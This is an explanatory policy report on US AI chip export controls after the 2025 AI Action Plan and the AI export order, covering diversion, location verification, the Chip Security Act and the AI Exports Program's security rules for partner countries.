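# Chip security in the 2025 AI Action Plan and the American AI export order

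## What the plan and the order say about chips

*America's AI Action Plan* is a list of policy recommendations to federal agencies that the White House published on July 23, 2025. On the same day, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which directs the Commerce Department to set up a program for selling American AI abroad as a bundle, from chips to finished applications. With these two documents (hereafter the plan and the order), the administration wanted to get American chips into the data centers of as many friendly countries as possible and to keep the best ones away from adversaries, above all China. Someone may later have to track the chips sold to friendly countries to keep them from reaching adversaries, but the two documents contain little detail on how the government would do that.

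### Why chips need export licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports and enforces export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, which developers use to train and run large AI models, because of their military uses. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses such chips to make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

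BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and require a license to export them, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer, and it can carry conditions. Once a chip is abroad, a company may still need a license to send it to another foreign country or transfer it to a new user in the same country.

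Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the chip is going and who is buying it. The regulations sort countries into lettered groups, and chips bound for some of those groups need a license. One of these groups includes China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023, sales to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or in Macau have also needed a license, even if the chips are for a data center elsewhere, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

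BIS can approve chip exports that require a license, and its policy on exports to China has changed more than once. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the case of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had modified for China to comply with earlier limits. BIS first required a license for it, then in August 2025 approved sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy further by moving some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

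Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. The warning signs in BIS's guidance suggest how people do it. The buyer never bought such chips before October 2022, or did not exist then. It has almost no online presence and will not disclose where its parent company is headquartered. The data center named in the paperwork cannot confirm that it has the power and cooling to run the servers. The buyer's address is a home, a virtual office or a freight forwarder. A reseller at such an address, in a country where the purchase needed no license, can ship the chips on to China.

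Sellers are supposed to catch this, but the law holds them responsible only for what they know or deliberately avoid knowing. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a limit on their liability. The government's own tool is the end-use check, in which US officials visit to confirm that an exported item is where the license says it should be and is being used as the license says.

### The Diffusion Framework and its withdrawal

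In its last days, the Biden administration tried to close the third-country route with one worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS issued on January 15, 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes the Framework as dividing the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners needed no licenses. License applications for China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where data centers could apply for advance approval with a presumption that BIS would grant it, but the rule capped the total computing power each company could place in each country.

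Besides controlling hardware, the Framework required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed American models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The Framework also set security requirements for storing advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

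Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Framework. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) defends the decision on the grounds that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. BIS promised a replacement "in the future" and meanwhile issued three pieces of guidance, on the risks of using Chinese AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend, on the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models, and on how to spot diversion.

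According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the rules in practice returned to what they had been in December 2024, when chips could be sold freely to many destinations but faced strict controls for China and other listed countries. So when the White House published the plan in July, no general rule set the terms for partner countries to buy chips.

BIS had stopped enforcing the Framework without repealing it. A year later, in May 2026, GAO found that the Framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they could not disregard the Framework, since the government has five years to bring a case. The Framework had also moved the license requirement for buyers with Chinese headquarters from one part of the regulations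 to another, and companies could no longer tell whether that requirement still applied. BIS confirmed only in 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring. BIS formally repealed most of the Framework on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The plan's wording

The plan's provisions on chips sold abroad are all in its third pillar, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security". They read as follows in AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

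| Subject | Lead | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack export packages | Commerce | "establish and operationalize a program" |
| Location verification | Commerce, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, with industry | "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" |
| Enforcement with the intelligence agencies | Commerce | "establish a new effort" |
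| Sub-systems of chipmaking machines | Commerce | "develop new export controls" |
| Protection measures shared with allies | Commerce and State | "develop, implement, and share information" |
| Diplomatic plan for an AI alliance | State | "develop" |
| Controls agreed by groups of willing countries | None named | "expand new initiatives" |
| Allies' adoption of US controls | Commerce and Defense | "coordinate with allies" |

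None of these items has a deadline.

Location verification, the idea that drew the most attention, has the weakest verb in the table, "explore". It means any method of confirming where an exported chip is after the seller has shipped it. The stated purpose is to make sure that chips are not in "countries of concern", a term the plan does not define. A few meetings with chipmakers would satisfy an instruction to explore the idea, but early readers interpreted it as something stronger. Crowell & Moring told clients that the Commerce Department was to identify features "to impose on advanced chips", and *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, 'Creative' Enforcement*, in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, referred to "potentially mandating" them. The plan contains no mandate, although a bill then before Congress did.

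The item on the intelligence agencies is firmer, at least in its first half. The Commerce Department is to establish a joint effort with them on chip enforcement worldwide, and to watch for new countries or regions through which chips are leaking. The second half says only that the better monitoring "could" be used to increase end-use checks in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no export control officer. This identifies a real gap but doesn't commit anyone to hiring the officers.

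The White House asked for actual regulation when it called for the government to "develop new export controls" on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies control the large machines but not many of their component sub-systems, so a Chinese manufacturer can buy parts for machines it cannot buy whole. This provision concerns China's ability to produce its own chips and does not address American chips already abroad.

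The four items on allies come with a threat. If a partner country "backfills", meaning that its companies sell China what American companies may not, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Under that rule, the United States requires licenses for certain foreign-made goods because their makers used American technology. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the plan's approach "carrot and stick".

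As an incentive, the plan's item on exports calls for the United States to sell its full range of AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". A group of federal agencies is to help close deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". These requirements are the plan's only security condition on foreign buyers, and the plan does not specify who approves them or what they cover. Crowell & Moring pointed out that the plan also never defines the alliance, and guessed that the security terms would resemble those from Trump's trip to the Middle East in May 2025.

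### What the order requires

The order turned the plan's export item into instructions with deadlines. It required the Secretary of Commerce to establish the American AI Exports Program within 90 days, by October 21, 2025, and to issue a public call for proposals from groups of companies. Those groups had at most 90 days from the call to submit their proposals.

Each proposal must offer a full-stack package, which has five layers:

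- hardware such as chips and servers, along with storage, networking and cloud computing
- tools for collecting, preparing and labeling data
- the AI models, and the systems built on them
- protection for those models and systems, including against cyberattack
- applications for particular uses, such as education, healthcare or agriculture

Proposals must also name the target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help the companies want. The security layer covers the models and systems, but not the location of the chips. The order sets no standard for this layer, so the companies propose their own measures.

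A separate clause in the order affects chips by requiring every proposal to comply with US export controls, rules on outbound investment and end-user policies, including "relevant guidance" from BIS. Guidance is normally advisory, but this clause makes following it a requirement for proposals. In July 2025, the most recent BIS guidance on AI chips was the set issued on May 13. A company that wants federal backing therefore has good reason to treat the warning signs and customer checks in that guidance as conditions for taking part.

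The Secretary of Commerce selects, or designates, the winning packages after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office. The order makes designated packages eligible for direct loans and loan guarantees, equity investments and co-financing, political risk insurance, credit guarantees, technical assistance and feasibility studies. The Secretary of State chairs the interagency group that coordinates this support.

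### Legal force

The AI Action Plan is a set of recommendations. Baker McKenzie advised clients that it was not legally binding and had "no immediate legal impact", and that agencies would have to act on each item separately.

The order is binding, but only on the government's own departments. The Secretary of Commerce "shall" set up the program, within existing law and as far as Congress has provided the money. A company that loses out or a foreign government that feels misled cannot use the order to sue, because its closing provisions rule out any enforceable right.

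Neither document changes the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on which exports need a license. Both documents came out on July 23, 2025, and a sale that needed a license the day before still needed one the day after. Companies exporting a designated package still have to apply to BIS if the chips are going to a country on the license list.

Changing that requires a rule from BIS. On February 26, 2026, the bureau sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review. The government's regulatory agenda had described it as a partial repeal of the Diffusion Framework, with a "more streamlined framework" to follow. BIS withdrew the rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

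### What both texts leave out

Neither the plan nor the order requires foreign buyers to protect model weights. A data center abroad that runs an American model may hold a copy of its weights, and anyone who steals that copy has the model without diverting any chips from the site. The plan calls for new technical standards for high-security data centers, but these are for the American military and intelligence agencies. The Diffusion Framework had required a license for the most advanced weights, but BIS removed that control in November 2026, along with most of the rest of the framework.

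The plan and the order also set no cap on chip numbers. The Framework's caps had limited how much computing power could accumulate in any one middle-tier country, whatever its government promised. They also made those countries second-tier, which was the administration's main diplomatic complaint, so their return in July would have been odd. The nearest substitute was a line in BIS's May guidance advising sellers to give extra scrutiny to data centers of 10 megawatts or more, but a buyer who passes that scrutiny can keep buying.

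The omission that caused the most trouble was chip rental. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can pay a data center in another country for time on one. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), one of the May 13 documents, narrowed this exemption only slightly. A supplier might need a license if it knew that a cloud provider would train models for companies headquartered in China and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but not if the, model was an ordinary commercial chatbot.

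Location verification would not have helped, because a rented chip is still where it is licensed to be. BIS closed much of the gap on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that repealed most of the Framework. Exporters now need a license when they know that chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China. The plan had given the Commerce Department the lead on nearly all chip matters, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this rule.

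## Checking where exported chips are

The government often doesn't know where a chip is once it leaves the seller. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after the first export. The bureau works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. Location verification, an idea in the plan, would add evidence from the chip itself.

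### How many chips reach China

Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That many chips would provide enough computing power for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

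The estimate of how many chips have been smuggled could be far off. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, but researchers have to guess how much nobody has caught. Feldgoise doesn't know whether that is 50% of the total, which would make the true volume twice the known volume, or 90%, which would make it ten times the known volume.

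There is better evidence that the trade is large and has grown. Epoch AI, a research institute, recounts that analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, thought in late 2023 that volumes were still fairly low. Reporters found widespread smuggling the following year. In 2025, more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips reached China in three months, according to Financial Times reporting cited by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

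In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

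### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing a signal between it and a trusted server. It works like this:

1. A server at a known address sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance.
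3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

No signal travels faster than its medium allows, and this one has to go out and come back. So if *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip after 4 ms. The signal has traveled at most 800 km round trip, so the chip is at most 400 km away. It is not in China, which is more than 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 ms. It could still be in Iran, whose coast is less than 300 km away across the Gulf. A reply within 2 ms would rule out Iran as well.

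A slow reply proves much less. A chip in the building next door might take 40 ms to reply if the network is congested or the cable takes a long detour. The formula then gives a limit of 4,000 km, which includes western China, and the server cannot distinguish a chip there from one next door. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that delay can only enlarge the area where the chip might be. Under the scheme it describes, a company would have to alert the authorities if that area became suspiciously large or reached into an adversary's territory.

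Good results depend on having trusted servers close to the data centers. Even then, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not two data centers in the same city, so a ping cannot confirm that a chip is at the exact address on its license. The method also requires the chip to be online and its key to stay secret, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a chip's location.

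*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that regulators use data from pings to focus their investigations and to find stolen or missing chips. Under the CNAS (2025) version, the owner would have to use software on the chip to prove that it is not in China.

### The CSET comparison

In October 2026 Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares pings with the alternatives. It examines five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning (GPS), pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

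Only physical inspections and pings were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. All the other methods, including GPS, which most people would think of first, fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

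That result establishes the ranking about as firmly as a simulation can, though only within the range of assumptions the team tried. It doesn't show how much smuggling either method would stop. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would raise smugglers' costs and deter some of them, but that the size of the effect was "unknowable". CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four criteria. It sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially once a ping has raised a suspicion, because an inspector can look at a particular rack of servers, while the location measurement has a 20-mile margin.

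### The Chip Security Act

Congress began work on a mandate before the White House published the plan. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, and eight House members from both parties followed with a House bill on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Cotton's bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

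Later versions of the bill allowed more ways to check where chips are and gave the Commerce Department more time to write the regulations. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, had first planned to give the department six months, Reuters reported. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, accepted pings, on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips, and any other mechanism the Secretary of Commerce approved. In August, supporters tried to attach the bill, now with a one-year deadline, to that year's defense authorization act, but the attempt failed.

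On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the think tank American Compass. The committee's text still gives the Secretary a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect.

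The committee text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department decide which mechanism to require. The department could choose audits alone, although supporters usually describe the act as requiring location verification technology. The text also calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, and an operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman (2026) makes both points in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but both points are plain from the wording.

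The bill's best chance is again the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the House a chip security amendment that opens with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress (Huizenga 2026). In July the leaders of the Senate defense bill planned to include the Chip Security Act in their package of agreed changes, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Banks's office. They also planned to include the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines.

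The act was still not law in early December 2026. Writing on December 5 in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch and MATCH acts.

### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

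This is Rep. Foster's memory of private conversations, and he is a cosponsor of the bill. "They never put anything in writing," he said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Other evidence also suggests that tracking is feasible. Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centers for security, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025. Google's experience shows that tracking works with a willing operator, but tracking at scale against an operator who wants to hide something can still fairly be called untested.

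Nvidia has since built much of what the bill would require. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The tool was optional for its first year. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use it. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking shipped products at customer sites and to appoint a chief compliance officer.

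According to Voltgrid News, the announcement left out a start date, the chip models it covers and the consequences for a company that refuses. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips by Nvidia's count, while the estimated number of smuggled chips is roughly four times that. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself. Only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation, so the older H100s and H200s, which smugglers have had years to move, can't use it.

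### What BIS has done since the plan

The first report of tracking after the plan came in August 2025, when Reuters wrote that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can expose a smuggling route, but it is no use once someone unpacks the servers. Meanwhile, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was discussing software or hardware changes to the chips themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*.

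BIS has not turned that discussion into a requirement. Its biggest step was the rule of November 19, 2026, which extended license requirements to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers with American headquarters. A license gives BIS a named user and address to check against, which it often lacked when a reseller in Singapore or Malaysia could buy without one. None of the changes the firm lists makes location verification mandatory.

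The licenses also mean more work for the bureau. As of July 2026, BIS was struggling to carry out even its existing checks because of its small budget and outdated technology, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). IAPS urged Congress to approve the White House's request of $313 million for the bureau for fiscal 2026, which has to cover every controlled technology, not just AI chips.

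### Who follows up the leads

BIS may gain little from new alerts if it can't keep up with its present caseload. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that companies would sort through most of the alerts themselves. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, companies would hold the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Checking a chip's location remotely also costs less than sending an official abroad, so BIS could save its inspectors for suspicious cases.

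The case of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows the risk of relying on companies. According to McGuire, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and no experience in the business, and it had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which needed no license because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang testified that Nvidia had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and conceded in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

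BIS did have a lead in this case. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's general counsel called the Commerce undersecretary in charge of the bureau in late summer 2025 to ask about its role in the matter. According to Yildirim's (2026) summary, *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe*, BIS staff then faced limits on investigating Megaspeed and had to route their requests to Nvidia through the undersecretary. If that account is right, neither more inspectors nor better data would have solved the problem, because location checks are most useful to an agency that is free to act on them.

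### Chips in the right place with the wrong user

A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which. An essay in Tech Policy Press uses this example to argue that tracking creates more problems than it solves. Megaspeed closely fits the example, since its main customer was to be the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Any Megaspeed chips that stayed in Southeast Asia to serve Alibaba would have passed a location check.

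IAPS distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who has access to it and what they use it for. Pings verify only location, so other tools have to cover the rest. The November 2026 license rule for data centers that rent to Chinese companies partly covers access. It applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between sites.

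The rule also covers chips already abroad. Data centers that were renting that much power to Chinese companies before November 19 have 90 days to obtain a license, or they risk losing access to future exports. Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide. To enforce the rule, BIS needs contracts and company records that show who a data center's customers are and who owns them.

### Legal sales to China

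BIS now considers sales of some chips to China case by case, including Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H20. It seems odd to build a tracking system to keep American chips out of China while licensing other American chips to go there. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that the H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power and train frontier models in the short term. They saw no sign of the sales' intended benefit, which was to weaken China's drive to replace American chips with its own.

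*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 and that several big Chinese internet companies had recently obtained around 10,000 each. The Hong Kong stock is larger than the estimated total number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The Chinese government was holding it up because it had not yet approved imports on that scale.

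The objection is therefore hard to answer for the H200, but it is weaker for the more powerful Blackwell generation, which American rules still bar from China. Chinese developers have the most reason to smuggle Blackwells, and according to FDD Action, Reuters has reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, trained a model on smuggled ones. Blackwells are also among the few chips that support Nvidia's attestation. But the administration could change the ban on selling them to China, as it did for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban into law for at least 18 months.

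## Security requirements for partner countries

A location check can show whether a chip is in the right country, but not how well its new owner protects it. The plan addresses protection only through an undefined phrase, "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", which the Commerce Department then had to define. The rules the department published for the exports program in April 2026 put nearly all the duties on American sellers rather than on the buying country.

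### From questions to a call for proposals

The Commerce Department announced the program on October 21, 2025, the last day the order allowed, according to *Press Releases* (2025) from the International Trade Administration, the part of the department that promotes American exports. Before asking for proposals, the department put 28 questions to the public in the Federal Register (2025) and got 238 comments.

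One question was whether the government should create a "trusted partner" program, and what criteria a foreign country would have to meet to buy an export package under it. Such a program would have made the plan's phrase more specific, because Commerce would have had to write down what it expects of a buyer. Another question was which conditions, beyond those already in law, companies should meet to get federal support.

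The call for proposals opened on April 1, 2026 without a trusted partner program. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt still spoke of delivering AI systems to "trusted partners around the world". The call sets no test for how a country becomes a trusted partner or loses that status.

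### One consortium's application

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. Suppose an American cloud company wants to sell an AI system for hospitals in Indonesia. To cover the five layers, it teams up with a data-labeling firm, a model developer, a cybersecurity company and a maker of medical software. As the "anchor member", the cloud company submits the proposal and deals with Commerce for the others. It must be an American company with no foreign parent, and it must affirm that it has experience selling abroad.

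A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team whose package goes on a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. Its proposal has to name a target market, such as Indonesia, but doesn't have to name the hospital group or data center that will use the chips. Because there may not be a buyer yet, Commerce can't examine the buyer's security at this stage.

What Commerce does examine is who supplies each layer.

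| Layer | Test for suppliers |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Presumed acceptable if at least 51% of its value is US content; products from country-of-concern suppliers need disclosure |
| Data tools, security, applications | No member based in a country of concern or majority-owned from one |
| AI models | Owner at least 51% American, with no controlling or ownership interest from a country of concern; looser rule for some open-weight models |
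| Whole package | No members, subcontractors or local partners based in a country of concern or majority-owned from one |

If the hardware is worth $200 million, $102 million of that has to come from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. A chip designed by an American company but made in Taiwan may add little to the total. The consortium calculates this share itself. Commerce may ask for changes if it learns the share is too low, but a package below 51% can still win designation. The test supports American manufacturing, and a server with no protection against theft could pass it.

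The bans on countries of concern are closer to a security rule. The call takes its definition of "countries of concern" from the 2026 defense authorization act. The cloud company could not hire an Indonesian installer with a Chinese majority owner, but it could hire one with a 40% Chinese shareholder, as long as that shareholder does not control the installer.

Commerce might not know either way, because a consortium generally doesn't have to name its subcontractors and local partners. It must describe the two largest outside suppliers in the hardware, data and application layers, plus anyone whose share it needs for the US content calculation. Commerce would rely on the cloud company's own checks for a small installer.

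The call is also more lenient about hardware than about who participates. A Chinese company cannot be a member or a subcontractor, but if it provides hardware products, the call requires only that the consortium disclose them. Chinese-made cooling equipment, for example, seems to be allowed if disclosed. The call does not define when a supplier becomes a subcontractor, so a cautious company would ask for clarification.

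The model test is stricter, but it has an exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A European open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys, secures and supports it, but a model from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek cannot.

### The security layer

The cloud company must describe the package's privacy and security measures and name the American cybersecurity standards they would meet, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". In its review, Commerce considers two publications by its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and again accepts comparable alternatives.

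The first, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, is a voluntary guide that lists results an organization should achieve, such as detecting an intrusion, without prescribing methods. The second, Special Publication 800-53B, is more specific. It groups security controls for federal computer systems into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much damage a breach would do. The call doesn't specify a baseline, so a consortium could plan for either the low or the high one and still claim to follow the publication.

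There is a case for this flexibility, because a chatbot for hospital appointments doesn't need the defenses of a site with 50,000 advanced chips, and an Indonesian hospital has to follow Indonesian law whatever NIST recommends. But Commerce could have kept the flexibility for small systems and still set a minimum for large ones.

The consortium must also describe its compliance program and list anything in the package that export controls might cover. Preliminary information is enough, since the consortium may not know who the users will be.

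### Decision and benefits

The Secretary of Commerce then decides whether the package is in the national interest. The call lists four considerations: compliance with the program's rules, the goals of the order, national security, and cybersecurity. These have no fixed weights, and Commerce can approve any number of packages.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* give one example of a national security problem: someone associated with a member is under criminal investigation or indictment over export controls. This is sensible to check, given how smuggling works, but it too concerns the seller.

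A successful consortium gets one or more of four benefits:

- introductions to foreign officials and government advocacy for its deals
- a place at the program's events
- priority review of its export license applications
- priority referral to federal lenders and other agencies

None of these guarantees a sale, a loan or a license. The Indonesian hospital project could depend on the license. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia now need one, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent and meets certain reporting requirements. The cloud company may therefore be able to ship without a license if it owns the data center, but if an Indonesian telephone company owns it, BIS has to approve the export first. Designation only moves that application up the queue.

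BIS can attach conditions to that license, and those conditions might require the Indonesian owner to accept security duties. The exports program itself does not impose any on the owner.

### What the call leaves to others

The call does not require tracking chips after delivery. The plan's recommendations to explore location verification and to set up the exports program are only a page apart, but Commerce did not make location verification a condition of the program. The call mentions model weights only in its rule on open-weight models, whose weights are already public. A consortium could include protection for secret weights in its security layer, and reviewers might give it credit, but it could leave this out and still meet the written requirements.

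The buyer's government does not have to promise anything either. It need not adopt its own export controls, admit American inspectors or limit who can rent the chips.

The White House asked for much stronger protection in another part of the plan, which covers data centers for the American military and intelligence agencies. Those sites must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to write technical standards for them with industry.

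The plan calls for the standards because these data centers will handle some of the government's most sensitive data. A hospital in Jakarta has no such data, and few foreign buyers could afford to build to that level. But the weights of a leading American model are worth as much to a thief when they are stored in Jakarta as when they are stored in Virginia. The plan or the call could have applied the new standards to the few foreign sites that hold such weights, but neither did.

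Foreign data centers face some rules from other parts of the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on chip rental, requires data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect Chinese ownership. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers. The U.S. Department of Commerce also negotiates terms with individual governments. Its agreement with Qatar has requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

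### Pressure on allies

The plan recommends two penalties for allies that backfill: the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs.

Suppose a company in an allied country uses American technology to make vacuum pumps for chipmaking machines. Washington restricts such pumps, but the company's own government does not. If Washington applies the Foreign Direct Product Rule to the pumps, the company needs an American license to sell them to China, even though they never pass through the United States. If it sells them without a license, BIS can cut it off from American goods and technology.

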